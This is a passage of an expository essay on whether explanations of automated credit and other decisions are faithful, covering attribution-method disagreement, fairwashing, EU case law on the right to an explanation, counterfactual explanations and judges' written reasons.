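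The letter that cites only utilization is more seriously flawed because it omits history. A longer history alone would have raised the score to 100, so history mattered a great deal to the refusal, and a faithful explanation would have to mention it. The arithmetic behind the letter is correct, but it explains only why the applicant scored worse than people with equally short histories. The equal split is also somewhat misleading, because it suggests that fixing one factor would recover 20 points, when it would recover all 40.

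Using a large reference group does not remove the problem. Suppose that out of 100 people, 50 have neither weakness, 30 have only a short history, 10 have only high utilization and 10 have both. Averaging over them gives utilization a share of 22 points and history a share of 14. If instead 10 have only a short history and 30 have only high utilization, history gets 22 points and becomes the leading reason. A change in the applicant pool can reorder a scorecard's reasons in much the same way.

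### Disagreement between methods and between models

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two almost always used several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

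Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. One dataset had twenty factors for each of 1,000 German loan applicants, and another had seven for each criminal defendant. The methods disagreed more about the loan applicants. They also disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about logistic regression, a simpler model based on a weighted sum. Separately, the researchers showed practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on when the two conflicted. The researchers classed 86% of the responses as arbitrary rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or as admissions of not knowing.

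The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. A gradient method measures how a slight change in an input would affect the model's output, while SHAP compares the applicant with other people, and both results may be accurate. But an applicant who sees "credit utilization" in a refusal letter cannot tell from it which kind of method the lender used.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) used SHAP throughout and varied the model instead. It trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then looked only at cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models, the rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means both models ranked the factors identically. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.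 The two models' top three factors were not the same in 76.8% of comparisons.

For example, two of the models made the same predictions about the incomes of 200 people in census data. The leading factors were mostly marital status, family relationship and occupation for the tree-based model, and education, sex and age for the logistic regression. Only the logistic regression's list would alarm someone checking for sex discrimination.

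Thackshanaramana also trained pairs of models on identical data, to rule out chance differences in training. A tree-based model and a logistic regression disagreed substantially in 61.9% of cases, compared with none for two tree-based models that differed only in their random starting number. This contrast may be exaggerated, because every tree-based pair had a correlation of exactly 1, which suggests that changing the number had no effect and the two models were the same. The study also used different versions of SHAP for the two types of model, which could account for some of the gap. With LIME, the gap between types was less than a third as large.

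Two models can reach the same answer by different calculations, and each attribution may describe its own model correctly. So even if the finding is right, it does not mean that the explanations are unfaithful. An applicant who asks why this lender refused is asking about this lender's model. But the finding does undermine the idea that the stated reason is a fact about the applicant, such as "your real problem is utilization", that another lender would also discover. It also means that a lender choosing between models of similar accuracy is partly choosing which reasons it will later give.

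### How accurate and informative the attributions are

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that attribution methods agree more about them. That would produce more consistent letters, but several methods can agree and all be wrong. A researcher can check whether an attribution is right only by knowing the true answer, which real data do not supply.

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) therefore used artificial data created from known formulas. Each dataset had twenty factors, of which only five or six affected the outcome. Katakam trained a neural network to predict the outcome, then compared each method's top five or six factors with the true ones. Random guessing would get 25% to 30% right. SHAP got 80% right when the factors simply added up, 52% when the formula involved curves and products, and 48% on a third task built around interactions. LIME did best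 on the additive task, at 92%, but fell to 37% on the interaction task, where SHAP gave half of its total attribution to factors that had no effect on the outcome.

Those figures probably make the methods look worse than they are. In the harder tasks, the formula for each possible outcome used only two to four factors, so a list of the "true" top five or six would have to include some that made no difference. The network had also learned its training data perfectly, including random errors, and may really have been using irrelevant factors. If so, a method that attributed part of the result to them was describing the network correctly. Katakam, who works at the consumer finance company Credit Karma, was also proposing a rival method, which came first on most of the measures. Still, as one would expect from the two-factor example, attribution works best when the model resembles a scorecard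 and the lender needs it least.

Even a correctly calculated attribution may not tell an applicant much. Suppose a second model deducts 40 points if utilization is high, history is short, or both. The same applicant again scores 60, and each factor is again assigned 20 points when the applicant is compared with someone who has neither weakness. Fixing either factor would be enough for approval under the original model, but the applicant has to fix both under this one. Because the explanations are identical, the applicant cannot tell whether fixing one factor is enough.

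Günther and colleagues developed a general theory of this sort of problem. They start with all the models that a reader considers possible and that would give the applicant the known score. They call an explanation *informative* if the models that also match it form a less complex set, meaning roughly a set whose members are less able to fit random data. SHAP explanations are not informative if the model could be a *decision tree* (a single flowchart) of any depth, because a deep enough tree can produce the required Shapley values for one applicant and still treat almost everyone else in any way. If the reader knows that the tree is shallow, SHAP becomes informative. These results assume an honest explainer and exact calculations, so better software would not change them.

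The theory sets a demanding standard for a refusal letter. It applies even to models that add up a separate curve for each factor, provided the curves can be jagged enough. For those models, SHAP recovers exactly how much each factor moved the applicant's score away from the average. That is surely worth knowing, but the explanation still counts as uninformative because it reveals too little about other possible files. This objection seems right for an applicant who plans to reapply, since they need to know about another possible file, their own after paying off a card. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how simple the model is, or guarantee that an explanation also holds for similar cases.

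### When the lender benefits from a particular explanation

So far, this section has assumed that the lender has no preference among the possible reasons. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this is unrealistic for a refused loan. A developer looking for faults in a model wants the most revealing explanation, and attribution can improve decisions in that setting. For instance, a lender that finds marital status among its model's leading factors can retrain the model before anyone applies. But once the lender has refused someone who might sue, it has an incentive to choose the explanation that is hardest to contest.

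Bordt and colleagues point out that the lender controls the attribution method, its settings, the model and the reference data. Each of these can change the explanation, and each has several reasonable options. In one of their demonstrations, changing the reference data from one population group to the whole population moved almost all of the attribution from one factor to another, as in the two-factor example. In another, the SHAP explanations for a medical model that was 96% accurate were hard to distinguish from those for the same model trained on random labels. They conclude that a complicated model generally has no unique "true internal reason" for a decision, so an examiner has no correct explanation to compare with the lender's.

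Some explanations are still better than others. Under the original two-factor model, the blame can be defensibly divided between utilization and history in several ways, but a letter citing income would be false whichever reference person was used. However, a lender may be able to mislead an applicant without saying anything false. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group without justification. The bank could tell a refused applicant that they would have received the loan with double the income. That might well be true, but it would hide the fact that belonging to the favoured group would also have been enough.

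The risk extends to explanations of a whole model. For *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues trained a model to predict from census data whether people had high incomes. The rates at which it gave men and women favourable predictions differed by 13 percentage points. They then found a short set of simple rules that matched the model's answer for 90.8% of people but had a gap between the sexes of only 5.8 points. For a model predicting whether offenders in Florida would reoffend, a similar explanation matched 74.8% of the answers and had a gap between racial groups of 8 points, compared with the model's 17. For every rejected woman they examined in the census data, they also found an explanation that gave her the same result and showed no gap between the sexes among people like her.

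In a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such accounts could also fit people whose data was not used to build them, and could carry over to other models. They expect fairwashing to be difficult to detect in practice.

These experiments show what is possible, not what lenders do, and a gap in rates does not prove unlawful discrimination. An account that is wrong about a quarter of offenders is not very convincing. The census result is more worrying, because agreement with nine decisions in ten sounds like good evidence that an account is faithful, but much of the unfairness can be in the remaining tenth. Popoola and Sheppard go further and argue that no post-hoc method can certify that a model's decision process is fair.

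Aïvodji and colleagues call these accounts rationalizations. An account is also a pretext if the lender knows what it conceals. But a lender could buy explanation software, prefer the version that leads to fewer complaints, and sincerely believe every letter it sends.

### Simpler models, fixed methods and outside tests

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that lenders and courts should avoid the problem by using *inherently interpretable* models, which people can follow directly. Rudin reasons that a separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model. An explanation may also reproduce the model's answers using different factors. For example, an explanation based on race could imitate fairly well the results of a model that uses only age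 and criminal record. Anyone who took that explanation literally would wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

Rudin calls it a myth that simple models predict less accurately on data organized into meaningful factors, as credit files mostly are. In a project on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms that Rudin's team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. A model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial product that requires more than 130 factors. Rudin suspects that simple models are less common than they should be partly because companies cannot easily charge for them.

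Thackshanaramana's figures suggest that interpretable models may be somewhat less accurate. Averaged over the 24 datasets, logistic regression was 79.2% accurate and the tree-based models were between 81.8% and 82.7%. With a gap of that size, a lender using logistic regression would make about three more mistakes per hundred applicants, and some of those would be refusals of people who would have repaid. However, the study used every model with its default settings. Rudin objects to comparisons of this kind because analysts can see where an interpretable model goes wrong and improve the data, which often matters more than the choice of algorithm. Few of the datasets concerned credit, and logistic regression is only one kind of interpretable model. The loss of accuracy for a lender is therefore uncertain, but it is probably small enough that a lender should have to demonstrate it before using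 it as an excuse.

Even with an interpretable model, the lender still has to decide what to write. The two-factor model is very simple, but it is hard to divide 40 points between factors that only matter together. Because the rule is visible, the lender can skip the division and write "high utilization combined with a short credit history", adding that improving either would have been enough. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this in disputes between opposed parties.

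A regulator could set the attribution method and the reference group in advance for lenders that keep complicated models. Lenders could then no longer choose a convenient comparison after seeing a case, much as participants in Uhlmann and Cohen's hiring experiment could not change criteria they had already committed to. This would not reduce predictive accuracy, and letters from different lenders would at least use the same method and comparison. But the official reference group could still be a poor choice. If it consisted mainly of people with short histories, every lender using the two-factor model would understate the importance of history. Lenders could also still influence the reasons through their choice of model.

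Outside tests can also catch some of these errors without loss of accuracy. An examiner with access to the model can run a counterfactual test on each letter in a sample, replacing the factors it names with values typical of approved applicants. If the score barely moves, the letter is suspect. The examiner should also change factors the letter omits. For the letter that cited only utilization, lengthening the credit history would raise the score from 60 to 100, revealing the omission.

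The examiner also has to change factors in combination. Under the model that deducts points for either weakness, correcting only one leaves the score at 60 because the other still triggers the deduction. An examiner who tested the factors only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. A computer can easily test all 190 pairs in a model with twenty factors, but there are soon too many larger combinations to test them all.

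Bordt and colleagues think that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the lender's explanations and look directly for discrimination. That is good advice for finding discrimination, but the examiner still has to compare the letters with the model to find out whether applicants received accurate reasons.

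## The right to an explanation in European law

In the European Union, a person who wants to know why software turned them down relies mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018. It covers many more decisions than American credit law, including decisions about jobs and phone contracts. However, its right to an explanation generally applies only if software made the decision without a human, and the person has to ask for it.

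The right comes from two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) read together. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their own point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

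Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears only in recital 71, part of the law's preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duties. Lawyers therefore argued for years about whether a right to an explanation existed. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that it did not, while Selbst and Powles argued that the information had to be good enough for people to use their other rights. On a narrow reading, a company could describe how its system generally works without explaining a particular refusal. Górski (2026) reports in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that an Amsterdam appeal court and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court required companies only to disclose the weights that factors carry across all cases. These weights can mislead an individual. For example, income might carry half the weight in a model overall, while one applicant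 was refused mainly because of credit history.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, continue or end a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. Under that reading, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain its formula, and a bank could not have explained a formula it had never seen.

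### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is now the leading judgment on the right to an explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria to explain the logic behind the assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that its trade secrets entitled it to say no more than it already had.

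The firm had sent CK only a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This information suggested that her credit was very good, but the phone operator had received a profile indicating that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. Richard de la Tour (2024) called this a "manifest contradiction" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an opinion advising the CJEU on the case.

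If the Austrian court's reading of the facts was right, the firm's account was not faithful, nor was it plausible to anyone who knew about the refusal. It was not necessarily a pretext, because the firm may have sent the result of a different calculation by mistake. CK could tell that something was wrong because the score was good, yet she had been refused. If the firm had sent a poor score with the same phrase about equal weighting, she would have had little reason to doubt it.

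The Federal Administrative Court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the firm had done enough, although the firm had told her nothing more. CK challenged this decision before the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked an expert what the firm would have to disclose.

The expert's list included the data the firm had used, the formula, the value the firm had given CK on each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted CK to receive the details of at least 25 comparable people the firm had scored at around the same time by the same rule. Somebody could then put those people's data into the formula and check whether it produced their recorded scores, which a formula made up just for CK would be unlikely to do.

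This would have been a good test of faithfulness, but it would have exposed other people's data and what the firm regarded as a trade secret. The Vienna court therefore referred the matter to the CJEU and asked, among other things, whether people must receive enough information to establish that the decision was "actually based on" what the company had told them.

### The procedure "actually applied"

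The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the particular result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so the company cannot simply hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. It also cannot refuse to explain because its system is too complicated. The CFPB took the same position towards American lenders in 2022.

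Under the ruling, CK could also use her right of access to her own data to obtain the profile the firm had supplied to the phone operator, if the firm had never sent it to her. The firm had to explain how it had arrived at that profile and why it differed from the score it had given her.

Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that a country may not decide such cases in advance. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret, or another person's data, must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person asking for the explanation may see. The CJEU left the Vienna court to decide what CK should receive.

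The judgment settled the basic question, but *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (Loredan, 2026) still describes the requirement as controversial. One important uncertainty is how faithful the explanation must be. The words "actually applied" seem to make faithfulness a legal requirement, at least in part. A firm that describes a method it did not use has broken the rule, even if it sincerely believes the description, because the right concerns what happened to the data.

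The law on omissions is less clear, because a concise explanation has to leave something out. The CJEU said that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used, but it did not expressly require the company to say how much each item counted. Richard de la Tour thought that the explanation should cover the criteria and their weighting. A firm might now argue that it only has to list "address, age and sex", even if the address determined the outcome. That argument should probably fail, because the CJEU also said that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it.

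### Who can check the explanation

In Richard de la Tour's view, the information must be complete enough for people to check for themselves that there is an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The CJEU did not repeat that phrase. Its answer to the Vienna court specifies what a company must explain but includes no means of checking the explanation, so CK is entitled to a true account but apparently not to the evidence needed to prove it.

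The standard in the opinion would have been hard to meet anyway. Richard de la Tour also thought that companies need not disclose algorithms, because people without technical training cannot understand them. But the Vienna court's expert had concluded that CK could not understand her profile without the formula. An independent specialist could have used the formula on her behalf.

Data protection authorities and courts are in the best position to check an explanation. An authority can demand all the information it needs for its work, so it could run the expert's comparison with 25 other people or a counterfactual test on the model. A court can appoint an expert, as the Vienna court did. However, the special procedure for trade secrets begins only when a company claims that it has a secret to protect. A firm that sends a plausible explanation and claims no secret may never have to show anyone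 its formula unless the recipient complains. CK's case may discourage people from complaining. She won in 2019, but more than five years later the courts were still working out what the company had to tell her.

The firm writes this kind of explanation after the decision, sometimes long after. If the firm has kept the data and the version of the model it used, the delay matters less when software made the decision than when a loan officer did, because the firm can rerun the software's decision.

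### Counterfactual explanations

The CJEU suggested one way a company could give a short, readable explanation that is still true of a complicated model. For credit profiles like CK's, it said the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

This is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. For example, a firm might tell someone in CK's position, "You would have received the contract if you had lived at your address for three years instead of one." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed using such statements in 2017, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Software looks for the smallest change to the person's data that reverses the decision:

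$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x'}\ \mathrm{distance}(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\neq f(x)$$

Here *x* is the person's actual data, *f* is the model's decision, and *x\** is the closest set of data that would have received the opposite decision. Most programs return a close set instead, because the closest can be difficult to find.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, list several advantages of counterfactual explanations. They take little computation, ordinary people can understand them, and the company does not have to reveal how its model works. They are also easy to verify, because each one reports the result of a test that an authority can repeat by running the model once on the altered data. It is harder to say what would confirm a feature attribution, since the share it assigns to each feature depends on the method and the reference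 group.

The main problem is that many counterfactuals can be true at once, so a company can hide discrimination by giving an accurate one, as the bank did when it mentioned only income. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. A company that can choose which to give will presumably mention the experience. Requiring companies to give the smallest change does not solve this, because somebody has to decide whether a year of experience is a larger or smaller change than a different race.

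A counterfactual that helps someone reapply will also rarely help them complain. To reapply, they need to know about things they can change, such as savings or experience, but discrimination complaints mostly concern fixed characteristics such as race or age. Even advice about reapplying can mislead if it treats connected facts as separate. For example, a person who takes a better-paid job to raise their income may lose points for being new in the job.

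To rule out discrimination, a company also has to test protected characteristics in combination, as an examiner does with the factors in a credit model. A model might reject a woman who is not white and accept her only if both her race and her sex were changed. With five characteristics and only one alternative for each, there are 31 combinations to test.

Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. Kenji could then ask about race even if the company preferred to discuss experience. This would be an improvement, because the company has an interest in the answer and would no longer choose the questions. But Kenji would still have to suspect the right factor, as anyone running a counterfactual test must.

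### What would justify reversing a decision

According to the CJEU, the right to an explanation exists mainly to let people contest automated decisions. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) proved in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that a counterfactual explanation does not by itself give grounds for reversing a decision, even when it reveals an obvious inconsistency. They judge a decision by the decision maker's own standards, so a lender's refusal is wrong if the lender would have approved the loan had it known the true probability that someone with the applicant's characteristics would repay.

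Suppose a lender rates applicants from 0 to 100, and the true chance of repayment happens to equal the rating, so people rated 20 have a 20% chance of repaying. The lender wants to approve anyone whose chance is above 50%, but its model doubles the true chance for everyone rated below 50. An applicant rated 20 gets an estimate of 40%, and the lender refuses the loan. The lender explains that a rating of 26 would have been enough, because the model would then have estimated 52%.

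The applicant correctly objects that people rated 20 and 26 are so similar that they should get the same answer. The model is wrong to treat them differently, but its mistake is approving people rated 26, who have only a 26% chance of repaying, so the lender was right to refuse the applicant.

The general proof is also short. If two people deserve the same decision and the model gives them different ones, one of those decisions must be wrong, but the explanation does not reveal which. Freiesleben and colleagues proved related results for two other methods. LIME might indicate that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances, which seems absurd. Under certain conditions, such a result proves that the model's estimates are wrong for some similar applications, but every decision on those applications could still be right. An *anchor* is a set of facts that almost guarantees the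 model's decision for similar people. If an anchor conflicts with a sound rule about who deserves a loan, the decision about some similar person may be wrong, but not necessarily the applicant's.

These results concern accuracy, so they do not affect complaints about forbidden reasons. If Kenji would have been hired had he been white, he has grounds to object no matter how well the model predicts job performance. Huang and Grote also set a lower standard, under which evidence is enough if it justifies a review. This fits the GDPR better, since Article 22 lets people ask for human intervention without first proving a mistake. But the reviewer still needs a reason to reach a different answer, and a counterfactual may not provide one.

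Freiesleben and colleagues discuss other evidence that could help an applicant challenge a refusal. The simplest is an error in the data. If an applicant proves that their file contains someone else's default, and the model approves the corrected file, the lender cannot defend the refusal without questioning its own model. To discover this, the applicant needs to see the data and have a way to run the model on a corrected version.

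People can also point to relevant facts that the model never considered. If software flags a student for cheating, the student might produce dated drafts of the essay. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that using more evidence does not make an ideal predictor less accurate on average. But real software usually has no place to enter drafts, so a person has to weigh them, and the student has to argue that they matter.

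Their most unusual proposal is to tell people how far equally good models disagree about them. Suppose a lender could have trained 100 models that fit its data equally well, of which 70 would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. This figure describes the lender's way of choosing a model, not the chance that this particular refusal is wrong. If refusal was the right answer, the model that refused made no mistake. But the applicant would learn that the outcome depended partly on arbitrary choices in training, which is a good reason for a human to review the decision.

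Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people may already have a right to all this evidence under the GDPR. The argument is strongest for errors in the data, because the CJEU confirmed that people can obtain their data to check it. It is weaker for the other proposals, since the judgment does not oblige a company to train 100 models or let customers experiment with the one it uses.

### Justification instead of explanation

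*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) concludes that existing explanation methods do not fully meet the law's demands. The paper examines data protection, the duties of company managers and others who act on someone's behalf, and product safety and liability. Each field requires different things of an explanation, and the methods are especially weak on correctness and on stating how confident one can be in the result.

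Górski thinks that better technical methods would miss the point, because consumers cannot do much with formulas and weights. A bank that sends them complies only formally. Górski would read the right to an explanation as including a justification, which sets out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual terms, and argues from them to the decision. Górski compares this to a judge's ruling, which has to give legal reasons that the losing side can attack, but is not expected to report the judge's brain activity or stray thoughts.

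A justification gives the applicant something to contest, which a list of weights does not. It may also improve decisions, since a bank that struggles to justify a refusal might reconsider it. It also commits the bank in the way Schauer described. But a justification, like the loan officer's appeal to the 40% guideline, need not describe what produced the decision.

The danger is greater when software writes the justification. Górski suggests that a language model could write justifications from the case file and the output of technical tools, supported by a layer of logical rules because such models sometimes invent facts. Such a system could be very good at finding a respectable reason for any refusal, including one that depended on a proxy for race. Unless somebody checks each justification against the scoring model, the bank would be producing rationalizations automatically. It would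 also have trouble showing that it had explained the procedure "actually applied". A sound rule would require the bank to state truthfully which facts affected the score and then argue that it was entitled to rely on them.

### Newer duties

The Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, places a more specific duty on banks. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can obtain a clear explanation of how the lender assessed their creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of any automated processing, and how that processing affected the decision. The consumer can also give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

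The directive covers more loans than Article 22 of the GDPR because the assessment need only involve automated processing. A bank cannot avoid it by having an officer look at a score and then approve or refuse each application. When an officer decides, however, only the scoring model's contribution is easy to check. The directive also limits lenders to relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The directive would probably not have helped CK, since an ordinary monthly phone contract is not a loan.

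The text does not expressly require the explanation to describe what the lender "actually applied". But like the GDPR, it refers to the "logic" of the processing, and Górski treats the GDPR as an important guide to interpreting the text. Courts may well require the same faithfulness as under the GDPR.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers a wider range of decisions. It applies to most of the AI systems that the act lists as high-risk, including many used in employment, education and essential services. A person can demand an explanation if an organization relies on one of these systems for a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". As with the directive, the right applies even if a human made the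 final choice.

Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski concludes that it leaves credit scoring to the directive. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, give credit scoring as an example of a system subject to the act's explanation duties. The two views are partly compatible, because the act also requires developers to document such systems and help the organizations using them interpret the results.

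Sovrano and colleagues rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on several properties that the act might require. DiCE, a popular program for generating counterfactuals, scored 5 for naming only factors that influence the result, 3 for leaving none out, and 1 for giving similar people similar explanations. These scores are expert judgments, not measurements. ChatGPT proposed the initial scores, and the researchers changed every one. Still, the ratings are consistent with the problem in Kenji's explanation, which was true but incomplete.

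Under the AI Act's original timetable, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, which would have delayed the rules defining high-risk systems but set no new date for Article 86. Under that proposal, the right to an explanation would have applied before the rules that determine which systems it covers.

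The same package proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. The new text would have replaced a person's right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with a description of when companies may make them. It would also have allowed a company to treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. People would have kept the right to contest the result. If the change led companies to automate more decisions, more people would need the kind of explanation that CK spent years trying to obtain.

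The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but relaxed Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The act allows fully automated decisions in more cases, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records. Companies must still inform people about significant automated decisions, and let them comment, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. British courts may take the judgment in CK's case into account, but it does not bind them.

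## Judges' written reasons

Górski argues that companies should justify their decisions, as judges do in written opinions, instead of explaining them. Judges have given reasons for far longer than lenders or software companies have, and lawyers have argued for about a century over whether those reasons describe how the judge really decided. More recently, a few researchers have tested judges to find out.

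French law appears to require the real causes of a judge's decision. A revolutionary statute of 1790, which Mathilde Cohen (2012) discusses in *Reason-Giving in Court Practice*, obliged every court to state "the reasons that determined the judge". The legislators distrusted the old royal courts and wanted to monitor the new ones. American judges have no general duty of this kind, although some rules require findings in particular types of case. They write opinions for only a small proportion of their decisions, as Liu (2016) notes in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*.

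A higher court can check whether an opinion gets the law right and fits the evidence, but it does not normally check whether the stated reasons were the judge's actual reasons. In *Fayerweather v. Ritch* (1904), the US Supreme Court held that a trial judge could not testify years later about what he had considered in deciding a case.

### A report or a justification

Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, described how he decided cases in a 1929 article, *The Judgment Intuitive*. He studied all the material, brooded over it and waited for a "hunch" about the right result. He worked out the logical argument afterwards, when he wrote the opinion. He thought that good judges generally worked this way.

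The article became a favourite of the legal realists, American lawyers of the 1920s and 1930s who doubted that legal rules explained much of what courts did. According to *Legal Reasoning*, a survey of the psychology of the subject, realists hold that judges reach a conclusion first and justify it afterwards, and that they make the same reasoning errors as everyone else. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge for more than three decades, took a similar view in *How Judges Think* (2008). He argued that an opinion is best understood as an attempt to show how the judge could have reached the decision by logical steps, though the judge most likely reached it by intuition.

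In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom replied to the realists that how a judge arrives at a conclusion is a separate question from whether the conclusion is justified. Similarly, a mathematician's proof doesn't have to describe how she first guessed the theorem. On this view, an opinion is a public argument that readers should judge on its merits.

Wasserstrom was surely right that the two questions differ, but a proof rules out the opposite conclusion, which most opinions cannot do. In a hard appeal, both sides have respectable arguments, and a competent judge could write a decent opinion for either. The opinion then establishes that the law allowed the result, but something else determined which opinion the judge wrote. The losing party has good reason to care whether that was a careful view of which argument was stronger or a liking for one of the parties.

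### How candid judges have to be

David Shapiro's *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987) argues that a duty to give reasons restrains judges only if they mean what they write. A judge who may sign an argument without believing it can reach any result that someone can argue for. Shapiro limited the duty of candour to what judges know about themselves, so it forbids pretexts but not sincere rationalizations.

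In *Judicial Sincerity* (2008), Micah Schwartzman defended the seemingly more modest requirement that judges believe their published reasons are legally sufficient to justify the decision. His reason was that people subject to a court's power are owed a justification they can assess. Under this requirement, judges need not disclose everything that influenced them. Suppose a judge sympathizes with one party, looks for a legal argument in that party's favour, finds one and believes it. The resulting opinion is sincere in Schwartzman's sense but not faithful, because it omits the sympathy that prompted the search.

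In her 2010 article *Sincerity and Reason-Giving*, Mathilde Cohen examines when legal decision makers may lie. Any strict rule is hard to apply to courts with several judges. One judge often writes for a majority, and may include an argument that only a colleague accepts in order to secure that colleague's vote. If every judge wrote a fully candid opinion instead, lower courts would have several sets of reasons and might not know which to follow.

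Another argument against candour is that people may stop accepting rulings if judges admit how much the law left open. *Lay Judgments of Judicial Decision Making* (Dan Simon and Nicholas Scurich, 2011) provides some evidence on this. Members of the public read three court decisions, each with one of four kinds of reasoning, and were asked to rate how acceptable the decisions were regardless of outcome. They could not ignore the outcome. They rated decisions highly when they liked the outcome, whatever the reasoning, and the kind of reasoning affected their ratings only when they disliked the outcome.

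So judges who write candidly probably risk little with readers who like the result. The readers who examine the reasons are mostly those on the losing side, who also have the strongest interest in knowing the real causes. But Simon and Scurich measured plausibility, and their participants could not find out whether any of the reasons had influenced a judge.

### One legal question and two defendants

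Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, ran a counterfactual test on 32 US federal judges attending a course at Harvard. The judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the wars in Yugoslavia. A general had supplied ammunition, fuel and officers to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that it was committing war crimes, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting them. The only question on appeal was whether the law required his help to have been "specifically directed" at the crimes. Both sides agreed that his help had not been, so his character was irrelevant to his guilt.

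Spamann and Klöhn varied the defendant and the precedent in a case they gave to judges. Some judges read about a Croatian general who expressed deep regret for the bloodshed and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. Others read about a Serbian general who had told the trial court that his "only regret about the war is that too few of Serbia's enemies died". Each judge also received one of two precedents from the same appeals court. One required specific direction for aiding and abetting, which favoured acquittal, and the other expressly rejected that requirement. In a survey, law professors predicted that the precedent would have the larger effect.

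The study's *Online Appendix* lists every vote. These are the numbers of judges who upheld the conviction:

| Defendant | Precedent favouring acquittal | Precedent favouring conviction | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Croatian general | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 |
| Serbian general | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 |
| Both | 9 of 14 | 11 of 18 | 20 of 32 |

The judges upheld the Serbian general's conviction 87% of the time and the Croatian general's 41% of the time. The precedent had no detectable effect, and the small observed difference was in the opposite direction from the one the precedent supported.

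Twenty-nine of the judges gave reasons, and these look like ordinary legal writing. The judges discussed the wording of the statute, what the general knew, how much his supplies had helped, and the danger of making every arms supplier a criminal. Nobody mentioned the Serbian general's remark or either man's nationality. One judge mentioned the Croatian general's remorse, but dismissed it and upheld his conviction.

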